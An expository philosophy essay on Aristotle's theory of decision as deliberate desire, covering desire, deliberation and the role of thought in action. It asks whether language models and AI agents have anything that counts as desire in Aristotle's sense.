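# Aristotle's account of decision as deliberate desire, and whether AI systems have the desire it requires

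## What Aristotle means by decision, and what the question about AI is

Decision (*prohairesis* in Greek) is central to the account of human action that Aristotle developed in the fourth century BCE. He defines it as a desire reached by deliberating. A person wants an end, works out how to bring it about, and comes to want a step they can take now. He also holds that thinking leads to action only when it serves something the thinker desires. Language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now produce long passages that read like deliberation, and software built around them acts on the results. Whether such a system decides anything in Aristotle's sense depends on whether anything in it is a desire.

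### The texts

Aristotle discusses decision twice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his best-known work on how to live. In Book 3 he examines when people deserve praise and blame, and he turns to decision because it reveals character better than actions do. In Book 6, while discussing the virtues of the intellect, he calls decision the origin of action. Book 2 of his *Eudemian Ethics* covers much the same ground as Book 3 of the *Nicomachean*. The two treatises also share three books (Davies 2022, *Prohairesis, Voluntariness and Virtue*). Book 6 is one of them, so its account of decision belongs to both. Scholars still argue over which treatise Aristotle wrote later.

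The theory of desire comes mostly from two other works. In *On the Soul* (often cited as *De Anima*), Aristotle sorts living things by their powers and looks for the power that makes an animal move about. *On the Motion of Animals* (*De Motu Animalium*) is a short treatise on how a desire moves a body.

### Desire and its three kinds

Aristotle uses *orexis*, desire, as his general word for whatever makes an animal pursue or avoid something. In *On the Soul*, he argues that every animal has desire because every animal has at least the sense of touch. Whatever can sense can feel pleasure and pain, and whatever finds things pleasant wants them. Plants feed and grow but sense nothing, so they have no desire.

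Aristotle distinguishes three kinds of desire: appetite (*epithumia*), spirit (*thumos*) and wish (*boulesis*). Appetite is desire for pleasure, and its standard cases are hunger and thirst. In an example from *On the Motion of Animals*, a creature wants to drink, perceives that something is drink, and drinks at once, without any inquiry. Spirit is the desire expressed in anger, as when someone wants to hit back after an insult. Wish is desire for an end that a person takes to be good, such as health or a happy life.

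Müller (2016), in *What Aristotelian Decisions Cannot Be*, distinguishes kinds of desire by what arouses them. Perceiving something as pleasant or painful arouses appetite and spirit, and can do so whether or not the person thinks they ought to want the thing. Judging that something is good arouses wish, so only a creature that can make that judgment can wish. Appetite and spirit are "non-rational" in that no reasoning has to produce them, but they can still be sensible, as an appetite for lunch may be. A wish, though "rational", can be mistaken, since Aristotle allows that a good person wishes for what is truly good and a bad person for whatever happens to look good to them.

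It is less clear where wish belongs in the soul. In the third book of *On the Soul* (online at Classics in the History of Psychology), Aristotle puts wish in the calculating part and the other two kinds of desire in the non-rational part. Bobzien (2014), in *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nicomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, instead puts all three in a desiring part and treats wish as the desire this part has when it listens to reason. If wish belongs to reasoning, a being that reasons about what is good may already have what it needs to wish. On Bobzien's reading, it also needs a desiring part that listens to reason.

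(Anyone who looks up these passages should know that the English version of *On the Soul* in both places has "appetite" for desire in general and "desire" for appetite.)

### Acting voluntarily without deciding

For Aristotle, a person acts voluntarily when the origin of the act lies in them and they know the particular circumstances. A man carried off by the wind does not act voluntarily, and neither does a man who wounds someone with a spear whose point he thought was covered by a button. A captain who throws cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm does act voluntarily, though nobody would do this for its own sake.

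Children and animals can act voluntarily. Aristotle gives this as a reason to reject the idea that acts of anger or appetite are involuntary, since that would mean no child or animal ever acts voluntarily. Paul Carron reads him as holding that children and animals can also be aptly praised and blamed. But they do not decide, because decision requires reason and thought. Adults can also act voluntarily without deciding, for example when they act on the spur of the moment. Aristotle draws a stricter line in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where, as Bobzien points out, he ties action in the full sense to the capacity to reason. He observes there that people do not say that toddlers or animals "act".

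So decision belongs to adults with developed reason, both good and bad. Liu (2016) notes in *Aristotle on Prohairesis* that the thoroughly vicious person acts on decision, and without regret. Saying that a decision involves reason describes how the desire came about, without praising it.

### What decision is not

Before defining decision, Aristotle rejects the views of people who identified it with appetite, spirit, wish or some kind of opinion.

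Aristotle denies that decision is appetite, because animals have appetite but don't make decisions. Appetite can also oppose decision within one person. In Bobzien's example, someone who has decided to eat healthily and then eats the donut acts on appetite and against their decision, while someone with self-control does the reverse. Aristotle gives spirit one line in *Book 3*, saying that acts of anger seem the least decided of all. Liu adds, from the *Eudemian Ethics*, that many decisions arise without appetite or spirit.

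Wish is closer to decision, but a person can wish for the impossible, such as never dying, and anyone who claimed to have decided on immortality would sound silly. A person can also wish for, but cannot decide on, things that their own efforts could never bring about, such as a particular athlete's victory. And wish is chiefly for an end, whereas decision concerns what leads to the end. For example, someone who wishes to be healthy may decide to take a walk.

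Aristotle takes more trouble to distinguish decision from opinion. People hold opinions about everything, including eternal things that no one could alter, but they decide only about what they can do. Opinions are judged true or false, while decisions are judged good or bad. Deciding on good or bad things gives someone a certain character, and holding opinions about those things does not. *Choice and Action in Aristotle* (Price 2016) also develops at length a grammatical difference, which is that one decides *to do* something but believes *that* something is the case. Finally, some people have fairly good opinions and still, through vice, decide on what they should not, so deciding well must require more than being right about what is good. This bears directly on machines that give good answers to practical questions.

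### The two definitions

After analyzing deliberation in *Book 3*, Aristotle defines decision as "deliberate desire of things in our own power" (1113a10–11; scholars cite Aristotle by the pages and lines of a standard edition). Each part of this definition narrows what counts as a decision.

For Aristotle, a decision is a kind of desire. Someone who has worked out the best thing to do but has no desire to do it has not yet decided. Aristotle calls decision a "deliberate" desire, and explains in the *Eudemian Ethics* that he means a desire "whose starting point and cause is deliberation" (in the translation Liu quotes). A man may want to walk because the evening is warm, and separately conclude that walking would help his heart. He has decided to walk only if that conclusion also makes him want to.

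"Things in our own power" excludes the past (no one decides to have sacked Troy) and affairs we cannot affect (no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians). It includes what friends can do on someone's behalf, since those acts still originate with the person who turns to them for help.

On Bobzien's account, a decision in Aristotle's sense lasts because it is a desire, whereas a decision in the ordinary English sense can be over in a second. It begins when a judgment ends the deliberation, and it normally continues until the action is complete. A woman who decides in March to learn to swim still has that decision in June, when she is in the water.

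The second definition describes decision by its role in action. In *Book 6*, Aristotle writes that decision starts action, and that decision starts from desire together with reasoning toward a goal. Decision therefore needs both intellect and a state of character, which in Bobzien's reading determines a person's ends. At 1139b4–5 Aristotle concludes that decision is either desiring reason or reasoning desire, and that a human being is an origin of this kind. The Greek is compact and hard to translate. W. D. Ross's version has "desiderative reason or ratiocinative desire", while Liu prints "desiring intellect or thinking desire".

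These two definitions differ slightly. In one, decision is a desire that deliberation has shaped. In the other, Aristotle seems willing to call it either reason or desire, as long as each qualifies the other. Liu thinks the choice of noun matters little, and compares the two elements to the concave and convex sides of one curve, though he grants that "desire" is probably the more accurate label. All the readings discussed here include desire, but they disagree about what kind. Müller describes the usual view as saying that decision comes from wish and deliberation alone. He argues instead that some decisions must include non-rational desire, such as deciding to have a cup of tea simply because it is pleasant.

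### "Choice" or "decision"

English translations of the same passages can seem to be about different things, because some translate *prohairesis* as "choice" and others as "decision". The difference comes from the Greek word itself. *Hairesis* means choice or taking, and *pro* means "before", either in time or in preference, as when someone puts one thing before another.

Aristotle's remarks support both the temporal and the preferential sense of *prohairesis*. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he connects the word with what someone has deliberated about beforehand, which suggests time. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he speaks of taking one thing before another and of considering what is better and worse, and Price concludes from this that decision always involves comparing alternatives. Price therefore prefers the translation "choice", as Ross did, while Terence Irwin uses "decision". Liu sees a shift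 of emphasis between the two treatises and argues for the broader, temporal sense. He points out that in the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle allows that an end may be reachable by only one means, and a person who works out how to use that means still arrives at a *prohairesis*, even with no other means to prefer it to. Davies adds a third possible sense, choice *for the sake of* something, and favours "decision" because it can cover all three.

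### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers start with nearly random parameters. They run the network over a huge amount of text, have it predict each next word or fragment of a word, measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. The training objective is the quantity that this process improves.

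A network with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and people or other programs score the attempts. For computer code, the score may record only whether the code passes its tests. The training procedure uses this score, called the reward signal, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In ordinary use after training, the parameters usually stay fixed and the model receives no reward.

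Developers turn a language model into an AI agent by running it in a loop with tools. A surrounding program reads the model's output and carries out any commands in it, such as opening a file, running code, searching the web or sending a message. The program then adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next output. If a person asks an agent to fix a software bug, for example, its output might first list possible causes, then call for the relevant file, then change a line and run the tests. If the tests fail, it might start again with another possible cause. In 2026 people use these agents to write and test software, search through documents and carry out research tasks under human direction, and an agent can work on a single job for hours.

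A log of such a run contains a goal, steps of reasoning from the goal back to something the agent can do at once, and then the act. A person who left the same record would very likely have decided, in Aristotle's terms. But we cannot tell from the agent's log whether anything in the system wanted the software to work. The first question, then, is whether anything in such a system plays the role that desire plays in a decision. Candidates include the training objective, the reward signal, the preferences that researchers infer from a model's answers, and internal states that resemble emotions. The second question is what the system could still contribute to a decision if nothing in it plays that role. Aristotle remarks in *Book 3* that people call in others to help them deliberate on important questions because they do not trust themselves to settle them alone. Such an adviser can reason well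 about how to achieve an end that only the other person wishes for.

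## Why thought alone moves no one to act

Aristotle's main argument that thought needs desire to lead to action is in *On the Soul*, Book 3, chapters 9 and 10. By "soul" he means whatever makes a living thing alive. He considers its powers in turn, asking whether each could be what makes an animal move from place to place.

### The candidates

In the translation on the Classics in the History of Psychology site, Aristotle argues that the power to feed and grow cannot be what makes animals walk. If it were, plants, which also have this power, would walk too and would have the organs for it. Besides, unless forced, an animal moves for an end, with some impulse toward a thing or away from it.

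Perception does not explain movement either, since many animals perceive and yet stay in one spot all their lives. Aristotle denies that these animals are stunted, with the power to move but not the limbs. He argues that they reproduce, mature and decline normally, so they lack nothing that belongs to their kind. If they had the power to move about, they would also have the parts to do so.

Aristotle gives several reasons why intellect alone does not move people to act. Much thinking, such as geometry, has nothing to do with what anyone should pursue or avoid. Even a thought about something frightening or pleasant need not include an instruction to fear or pursue it, though the thinker's heart may jump. People sometimes think they ought to do one thing but, through weakness of will, do what they have an appetite for instead. And a person can have medical knowledge without healing anyone (433a4–6),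 so something other than the knowledge must control whether they act on it.

The doctor is the best known of these examples, but it is weaker evidence than the example of the weak-willed person. A doctor who is having dinner isn't healing anyone, which shows that knowing medicine is not enough to make someone act. But knowing medicine is different from thinking "I should treat this patient now", and an opponent could hold that such a thought moves people on its own. The weak-willed person, however, has a thought of this kind and acts against it.

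Desire, the last candidate, also seems to fail at the end of chapter 9, because people with self-control have appetites but refuse to act on them.

### Desire as the single mover

Chapter 10 starts again with two candidates for what causes movement, desire and intellect. Aristotle counts imagination as a sort of thinking here, because other animals have nothing closer to thought and many people follow their imagination against what they know. He means practical intellect, which works out how to reach an end the person desires. The action starts from the last step of this thinking.

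Aristotle then argues that the two candidates, desire and intellect, reduce to a single mover, desire. If they were separate movers, they would have to move animals through some feature they share. But intellect never moves anyone without desire, since a person who acts on a calculation also acts on a wish, and wish is a kind of desire. Yet desire can move people against their calculations, as appetite does in weakness of will.

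A self-controlled person who wants a third drink but refuses it out of a wish to stay healthy is also moved by a desire, though not the one they resist. Aristotle adds that such conflicts arise only in beings with a sense of time, because we hold back by reasoning about the future, while appetite responds to what is at hand. The desires that move us are therefore many in number but one in kind.

Stefani and Grison (2026), in *Sobre a função do desejo na escolha dos meios na ética aristotélica*, follow Carlo Natali in treating desire as the moving cause of an action and practical intellect as its formal cause. Two equally thirsty people may set off in different directions because only one of them knows where the well is. What they know determines which way they walk, but neither would be walking without the thirst.

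### The good, the desire and the animal

Aristotle next describes how the movement passes along (433b13–19). At the start is an unmoved mover, which is the good that the animal can get or bring about by acting. Then comes a moved mover, the desire, which the good arouses and which in turn moves the animal. The animal is the thing moved. (Desire works on the limbs through some bodily instrument, which Aristotle compares to a ball-and-socket joint, where one side stays still while the other turns.)

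A thirsty man crosses the room because he sees water on the table and wants it. The water is the good that moves him, though it does nothing itself. Often the good does not even exist yet. A doctor can get out of bed at three in the morning for the sake of a patient's recovery while the patient is still very ill, because an object of desire moves someone by being thought of or imagined. The object must be something that action could bring about, so it cannot be anything that is fixed forever. It need not really be good, as long as it appears so.

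In *Can reason establish the goals of action?*, Bermúdez argues that an animal can be the origin of its own movement even if the chain begins with an object outside it. To the objection that the animal might then seem to be reacting to a push, Bermúdez replies with Aristotle's remark that the smell of food is pleasant to the hungry and not to the full. The smell is the same in both cases, but the animal is moved by the food as it appears to that animal, which depends on the animal's own nature and condition.

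### Asserting and pursuing

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that pursuit and avoidance are to desire what assertion and denial are to thought. Someone who thinks that a walk would do them good has made a complete and perhaps true assertion even if they stay on the sofa, whereas someone who desires the walk is already, to some degree, going after it. Aristotle concludes that a good decision needs both true reasoning and right desire, and that the desire must pursue what the reasoning asserts.

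A few lines later he writes that thought "itself moves nothing" (1139a35–36), and that only thought directed to an end and concerned with action can move us. On this view, practical thought helps to start action, but only because someone desires the end it is directed to.

*On the Soul* makes a similar comparison in book 3, chapter 7. Perceiving something is like merely saying a word. When the thing is pleasant or painful, it is as if the soul affirmed or denied it, and the animal pursues or avoids it. Aristotle's example is a lookout who sees a beacon, notices that the fire is moving, and recognizes the enemy. Judging the fire to be bad takes a further step, because a thing is good or bad for someone in particular, while a statement is simply true or false.

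### Knowledge that can cure or kill

Aristotle argues for the same conclusion in *Metaphysics* Theta 5 (the fifth chapter of the ninth book, 1048a8–15), without relying on weakness of will.

1. Some powers involve no reasoning, such as the power of fire to heat. When fire meets something it can heat, in the right conditions, it must heat it.
2. Each of these powers has a single effect. Fire heats and never cools.
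3. Knowledge can lead to either of two contrary effects. A doctor can use medicine to make a patient well or ill.
4. If knowledge worked as fire does, a doctor who met a patient would have to make the patient well and ill at the same time.
5. Nobody can do that.
6. So something other than the knowledge must settle which effect comes about, and this is desire or decision.

Aristotle then reintroduces necessity by arguing that a person who has the knowledge, meets a suitable patient and decisively desires one of the two effects must produce it. Someone who wants both effects at once still will not produce both, because they never had the power to produce them together.

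Scholars disagree about the third step. Charlotte Witt, Stephen Makin and Jonathan Beere take medicine itself to be a power to produce either health or disease. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) argues that medicine is only a power to understand them both. Health is a certain balance in the body and disease is the lack of that balance, so anyone who can define health can also define disease. On this reading, a doctor uses that understanding to heal or to poison, depending on what the doctor desires. W. D. Ross took this view in 1924, writing that the same knowledge goes with a desire to cure in one case and a desire to kill in the other. Aristotle's conclusion follows on both readings, but it is easier to see on Ross's, where medical knowledge is only understanding and so cannot start an action by itself.

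Still, steps 1 to 5 establish only that *something* must settle the matter, which could be a coin toss or an order from the king. A human doctor who goes along with either presumably wants to, or wants to avoid what happens otherwise, so the decision still depends on desire. But we can say this only because we already know that doctors want things.

### A model that can argue either side

A language model can write a persuasive case for raising bus fares and then, in reply to another request and with the same parameters, an equally persuasive case against. What it has learned about bus fares does not determine which case it writes, just as a doctor's knowledge of medicine does not determine whether the patient recovers. By Aristotle's argument, something other than knowledge must determine which case the model writes.

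When a user asks an AI system for an essay, the instruction sets the goal and expresses what the user wants. The argument that thought alone moves no one to act can therefore be sound even if the only desire involved is the user's. The user is like someone who wants a cure and tells a doctor to provide it, except that we have no prior reason to think this doctor wants anything.

A model should give the same output whenever the input and the random choices along the way are the same, but this does not make it more like fire than a person is. Aristotle thinks that the doctor, too, *must* act once she has the knowledge, the patient and a decisive desire. The difference depends on whether a desire settles the outcome, and whose desire it is.

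Instructions also leave many choices open. If someone only asks whether the town should raise fares, a model may give the same answer nine times out of ten. An agent fixing a software bug may have to choose between a quick patch and a thorough rewrite when its user has mentioned neither. In such cases, something in the trained network makes one outcome more likely, and the software also usually picks each word partly at random. *Metaphysics* Theta 5 gives us a reason to look for whatever settles the outcome. We would need to know what else it does before calling it a desire.

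### Is the argument circular?

A father gets up at night for a crying baby. He has no appetite for it and he isn't angry, but he thinks he should get up, and he does. Thought seems to have moved him without desire. Aristotle would reply that the father wishes to look after his child, and that a wish is a kind of desire. But if the only evidence for this wish is that the father got up, then no case could count against the claim that we act only from desire.

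Aristotle's vocabulary adds to the worry. Stefani and Grison recall Martha Nussbaum's suggestion that he chose the word *orexis*, or more probably invented it, to name what all goal-directed movement in animals has in common. The word comes from a verb for reaching out. If "desire" just means whatever causes such movement, it is true by definition that no animal pursues anything without desire.

The first of two replies is that Aristotle does not define wish by its effects. People can wish for things they have no power to bring about, such as immortality. So a wish has signs other than the action it leads to, and it makes sense to ask whether the father has one. For example, he may be relieved when the crying stops, or upset if someone prevents him from going.

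The second reply is that people can judge that they should do something without being moved to do it. Weakness of will is only partial evidence for this, because an opponent can say that judgment moves people by itself unless a strong appetite gets in the way. A better case is a listless person who sincerely thinks they should phone a friend and has no appetite to do anything else, but still doesn't reach for the phone. If that can happen, nothing is blocking the judgment, so something other than judgment is missing. It is reasonable to call this "desire", though the case doesn't show that desire has to be a separate state in people who *do* act on their judgments.

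So Aristotle's thesis is partly a matter of definition. But it also includes the claim that the same general kind of thing moves both a thirsty animal and a person who acts on reasons, and that claim could be false.

### Can reason produce a desire?

Even if nobody acts without desire, reasoning might create the desire. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, denied this and called reason the slave of the passions. On a Humean reading of Aristotle, reasoning finds the means to ends that non-rational desire supplies. Bermúdez names William Fortenbaugh as a defender of this reading and notes that few others accept it in full.

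Jessica Moss defends a related view, that perception and imagination set our ends. According to Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, Moss thinks that we acquire our ends mainly through habit. A woman who has come to enjoy acting generously finds it pleasant just to imagine doing so again, and this is enough to make generosity one of her ends. Reason may do no more than label the end "good" so that she can use it in deliberation.

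The best evidence for this side comes from the *Eudemian Ethics* (1227b), where Aristotle argues that virtue rather than reasoning makes a person's goal correct, because we don't reason our way to a goal. We have to start from the goal, as a theoretical proof starts from its hypotheses. He says something similar in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade.

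On the opposing reading, wish belongs to reason. Its defenders include the second-century CE commentator Aspasius, John Cooper, Norman Dahl and Terence Irwin, and Hämäläinen sides with them. He points out that in Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes reason as urging people toward what is best, while non-rational desire can obey or resist it. In Book 6, Aristotle adds that good habits don't make anyone fully virtuous without practical wisdom. Hämäläinen concludes that it takes reason to see an end as good, and that to wish for something is to desire it because one sees it as good.

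Supporters of this reading can also cite the line in *On the Soul* that places wish in the calculating part (432b5–6), but it is weaker evidence than it might seem. Aristotle writes it while criticizing other thinkers for dividing the soul into parts, because their divisions would split desire, a single power, among all the parts. He may be describing where wish would fall in *their* scheme.

Several interpreters give reason a large role without having it produce ends from nothing. For David Wiggins, Irwin and John McDowell, character supplies a vague end, such as "acting well", and reason works out what that means in a particular situation. For Price and Sarah Broadie, reason checks an end against everything else the person cares about and can reject it. Bermúdez objects that in both versions reason still depends on what character has already made attractive. But he also thinks Moss cannot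 explain how reason governs the non-rational part of the soul, as Aristotle insists it should. His own proposal, "indirect intellectualism", aims to keep both of Aristotle's claims.

The passage from the *Eudemian Ethics* is strong evidence that no one can *argue* their way to an ultimate end. But reason may still recognize an end as good without arguing for it, and Hämäläinen needs only that possibility. On either reading, thought does not move anyone without desire. Reasoning leads to action either by serving a desire or by giving rise to one.

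If the Humean reading is right, an AI system that began with no desires could not acquire one by reasoning, however well it reasoned. On the other reading it might, and we would then need to find out whether the system really judges ends to be good or only produces sentences that express such judgments.

### What a state must do to count as a desire

The arguments above imply that a state in an animal or a machine must play three roles to count as a desire in Aristotle's sense.

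- It settles between options that the agent's knowledge and abilities leave open, as the desire to cure does for the doctor.
- It starts movement, so that the agent goes after the thing and does not merely describe it as worth having.
- It is directed at something as good, whether or not the thing really is good.

Desires often fail to settle what a person does or to start movement. When a self-controlled person resists an appetite, it does neither, and a wish to live forever never could. These states still count as desires because they belong to kinds of state that do both when nothing stronger opposes them and their object is within reach. To test a machine for desire, we therefore have to ask what a state would do in different circumstances.

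"Good" in the third role is meant broadly. In *Aristotle on Desire*, Pearson distinguishes the good that every desire aims at from the narrower good that only wish aims at. When a dog wants its dinner, the food appears to it as something to go after, though the dog has no opinion about what is good. Bermúdez holds that this appearance is all Aristotle requires of non-rational desire.

Finally, a single state has to play all three roles. The dog's hunger makes it choose the bowl over the basket, gets it across the kitchen, and is hunger *for* the food. In an AI agent, different things could do these jobs. The user's instruction might determine what the agent does, the surrounding program might carry out the command, and the model might generate text describing the result as good. The agent could then behave just like someone acting on a desire, although no part of the system had one.

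## How deliberation turns a wish into a decision

A person can wish for years to be healthy without ever going for a walk. In Book 3, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes deliberation (*bouleusis*), the reasoning that takes someone from a wish like this to something they can do now.

### The search

Deliberation, as Aristotle describes it, works backwards from an end (1112b11–1113a2).

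1. The person takes the end for granted and asks what would bring it about.
2. If several things would, they look for the one that would do it most easily and best. If only one would, they ask how it would do so.
3. They then ask what would bring about *that* thing, and so on.
4. They stop when they reach something they can do themselves, or can get a friend to do.
5. If they need something they cannot get, such as money, they give up.

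The person therefore starts with the step they found last. Aristotle compares this to how a geometer works out how to construct a figure, by imagining it finished and working backward through what must come before it until they reach a line they already know how to draw. He adds that all deliberation is a kind of search, but some searches, such as those in mathematics, are not deliberation.

A person who gives up on one means can keep the end and look for another means. Price pictures the search as a tree, in which a person who finds one branch blocked goes back to the last fork and tries another. A woman who wants to see her brother by Friday may find that no trains are running. She gives up on the train and looks for a bus. If there is no bus and nobody can drive her, she gives up on the visit.

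People do not deliberate about everything that comes up while deciding what to do. They perceive whether something is bread and whether it is properly baked, and Aristotle says that anyone who deliberated about this too would go on forever. People who can write also do not deliberate about how to form letters, since we deliberate only where something is in doubt.

Aristotle says little about how to find the "easiest and best" way. In *On the Soul* he remarks that choosing between two actions requires a single standard for measuring both (434a7–10). For Price, the comparison involves more than efficiency, because the person also wants to act well overall. The quickest way to raise money for a friend, for example, might be to cheat somebody, which would not be acting well.

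Scholars disagree about whether every decision requires actual deliberation. Aristotle writes that staying calm in a sudden alarm seems braver than staying calm in a foreseen danger, because the first kind of calm must come from character and not from preparation (1117a17–22). This can suggest that the brave person decides without deliberating. Cooper and Irwin propose that some of the deliberation may have happened in advance. Price grants this but does not find it very helpful. He concludes that sudden acts of courage express a person's character without being decisions, since Aristotle twice rules out deciding on the spur of the moment.

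### The doctor who warms a patient

In *Metaphysics* VII.7 (1032b), Aristotle gives the example of a doctor who wants to make a patient healthy. She reasons that health requires a balanced state of the body, and that balance in this patient requires warmth. Rubbing the patient would produce warmth, and she can do that now.

The doctor reasons from health to balance, then to warmth, then to rubbing. The treatment follows the reverse order, since she rubs the patient, who becomes warm, then balanced, then healthy. Aristotle calls the reasoning "thinking" and the treatment "making", and says the making begins where the thinking ends.

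Aristotle does not mention desire in this example, because he is explaining how a craft produces its results. But a medical student who wishes to pass an examination could write out the same four steps, reach "rub the patient" and go on to the next question. The doctor actually rubs the patient, because she started from a wish to heal them.

An example from *On the Motion of Animals* (701a17–23) makes it harder to say that reasoning ends before action begins, as the division into thinking and making might suggest. A man needs a covering, and a cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak. He should make what he needs, so he concludes that he should make a cloak. Aristotle says that this conclusion *is* an action, although the man still has to work out where to start.

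Price explains this by imagining a visit to a friend who is drawing and calculating. The friend says he is busy making a cloak. He hasn't cut any cloth yet, but he has settled on making the cloak, and the drawing is part of making it. On this reading, thinking can be part of an action once the person has stopped asking whether to do it.

### From wanting the end to wanting the act

The doctor starts out wanting the patient to be well, and deliberation leads her to want to rub this patient's arms and legs, which she had no desire to do before. Aristotle describes this change when he says that when we have judged as a result of deliberating, we desire in accordance with our deliberation (1113a11–12).

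Price suggests that the change happens step by step. The doctor first wants to heal, and her reasoning leads her to want to restore balance, then to produce warmth, then to rub the patient. Bobzien emphasizes the judgment that ends deliberation. While someone is deliberating, at least two courses of action are still open. The judgment leaves only one open and helps to cause a desire for it.

The new desire still involves the old end. Aristotle says in the *Eudemian Ethics* that every decision is "of something and for the sake of something" (1227b36–37, in Price's translation), so the doctor decides *to rub the patient in order to heal him*. Her decision is therefore a single state, not a wish for health plus a separate urge to rub. If she learns that the patient has a fever and that warming would hurt him, she has no leftover desire to rub that she needs to resist, because she wanted to rub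 him only as a way to heal him.

Price adds that the deliberation that leads to a decision has to begin with a wish *to do* something, such as heal a patient, and not just a wish *that* something happen. It ends with something the person can do at will. To illustrate the difference between the two kinds of wish, he imagines that his local council has failed to clear the snow outside his house and that he keeps walking along the pavement in the hope of slipping and then suing. He intends *that* he slip, but he does not intend *to* slip, because the slip has to be an accident.

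Wanting an end does not always lead to wanting the means. Müller points out that someone can want a bowl of soup and know how to get one, but find making it such a bother that they never come to want to make it, even though they still want the soup. Price describes a related case in which a person works out what an end would involve and comes to doubt that it is a good idea. The woman who wants to see her brother may find that the only flight costs a month's wages, and decide to phone him instead.

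These cases support Stefani and Grison, who argue against the common view that desire sets the end and reason alone picks the means. A person who has found the best means still has to accept the conclusion, and may not, whereas on the common view finding the best means would be enough for a decision.

Müller also argues that some deliberation starts from an appetite. He cites Aristotle's view that harmless pleasures, such as games, are not part of a happy life and do not lead to one, but that good people need them to relax. A good person who considered only what they wish for would always find something finer to do than drink a cup of tea. So if they decide on the tea, an appetite must be part of what moves them. In Müller's account, the appetite comes first, and the person then checks whether the tea would be unhealthy, shameful or too expensive.

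Müller concedes that Aristotle never explicitly describes a decision to relax, so this is an inference about what Aristotle's theory needs. Price would resist it, because he holds that every decision aims at acting well. They also disagree about the doctor, whose decision Müller thinks can be purely technical, made for the patient's health without considering what makes a life good.

### One state or two

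In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle seems to divide decision into two parts. He says it is neither simply wish nor simply opinion, but opinion together with desire, when they are the conclusion of deliberating (1227a3–5). Ramos-Umaña (2023), in *Filosofía del deseo 3*, reads this literally. A man who wants a balanced diet considers a fruit cocktail, a granola bar and a salad. He comes to think the salad is best and to desire it, and his decision consists of both that opinion and that desire.

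Ramos-Umaña is answering Alfred Mele, who set out three possibilities in 1984. Decision could be a compound of wish and opinion. It could be something new that comes from them, as a mule comes from a donkey and a horse but is neither. The third possibility is that Aristotle never made up his mind. Mele rejected the compound for lack of textual support, but Ramos-Umaña replies that the passage in the *Eudemian Ethics* supports it.

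Bobzien thinks that a decision is a desire, and that the judgment that ends deliberation helps cause the decision but isn't part of it. David Charles, whom Price quotes, instead thinks that a decision is one state in which desire and intellect are "inextricably connected", and that this state can be true or false. Price objects that calling a decision true or false conflicts with Aristotle's contrast between decision and opinion. Price thinks that judging an act good and desiring it are closely related but distinct, and that neither simply produces the other.

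Having both a desire and an opinion cannot be enough for a decision. The man who wanted to walk because the evening was warm also thought that walking would help his heart, but his desire didn't depend on that opinion. Ramos-Umaña can deal with this case, since Aristotle requires both the desire and the opinion to be conclusions of deliberation. But then it is mostly the connection between them that makes them a decision, and his view comes closer to Bobzien's.

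Aristotle's phrase in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, "deliberate desire", fits Bobzien's reading best because it describes one thing, a desire that came about through deliberation. The *Eudemian* passage is harder to reconcile with her reading, although Aristotle could be listing what goes into a decision without claiming that it has two parts.

The dispute matters when someone concludes that an act is the thing to do but does not do it. On one view, decision is a desire that judgment helps to cause, so a person can fully make the judgment and still lack the desire. On the other, judging in the relevant way that an act is the thing to do is already desiring it, so a person who lacks the desire has not really made the judgment.

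### Do we deliberate about ends?

Aristotle says that we deliberate "not about ends" but about *ta pros to telos*, which translators often render as "means". On the narrow reading, he is talking about causes and effects, as when rubbing produces warmth. This reading fits the doctor well but is less suited to cases where the end is vague. Someone who wishes for a good life cannot ask what would cause it until they have some idea of what it would contain.

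Wiggins, Cooper and Irwin therefore give deliberation a second task. The Greek phrase literally means "the things toward the end", and they take these to include the parts of an end as well as its causes. Wiggins's examples of ends are a satisfying profession, an interesting holiday and an amusing evening. A person who wants one of these usually has only a vague description of it, and has to find out what would really fit that description before looking for ways to get it. Irwin adds that someone who identifies the parts of an end comes to wish for them too, so deliberation can produce new wishes.

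*Metaphysics* Zeta 7 gives this reading some support. Aristotle says there that warmth in the body is either a part of health or leads to something that is a part of it (1032b26–28). So even in his medical example, a step toward the end can be part of the end.

Defenders of this reading also say that a doctor takes the goal of healing as given only while treating patients. She may well have deliberated years earlier about whether to become a doctor.

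Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, thinks that Aristotle meant what he said. She makes several objections to the wider reading.

- If "the things toward the end" include what the end consists in, then nothing is left for "the end" to mean, and Aristotle had no reason to contrast the two.
- When Aristotle investigates what happiness is, he uses Greek verbs for considering, examining, searching and defining. He never says that he is deliberating about it.
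- We deliberate only about what is in our power. Nobody has the power to change what happiness is, or to make medicine aim at something other than healing. A doctor who said that her end was to give tax advice would not have chosen an unusual end for a doctor. She would have misunderstood the word.
- A trip to the pub, a game of pool and a night of television are not three definitions of "an amusing evening". They are three means to one.

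Cammack thinks that deliberation is only one kind of reasoning and that we grasp ends with another part of reason, intellect (*nous*), so she does not conclude that ends are irrational. She also allows that a whole community can deliberate about the purpose of its doctors, for example by debating assisted suicide.

Cammack's point about vocabulary is good evidence about the word "deliberate", but the pub example is less convincing. The hours in the pub are the amusing evening, so going there doesn't cause it in the way that rubbing causes warmth. If Cammack counts the pub as a means, she accepts that deliberation covers the parts of an end. She and Wiggins would then agree that the person choosing between the pub and the television is deliberating, but disagree about what to call the thing chosen.

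The argument from what is in our power also proves less than it seems to. Nobody can change whether warmth restores balance, but the doctor still has to consider this when she deliberates. Similarly, a person might have no power over whether friendship is part of a good life, but still need to think about it before deciding whether to move away from their friends. Cammack could answer that this thinking is philosophy and that deliberation begins afterwards. That fits Aristotle's vocabulary, but in practice people often do both at once.

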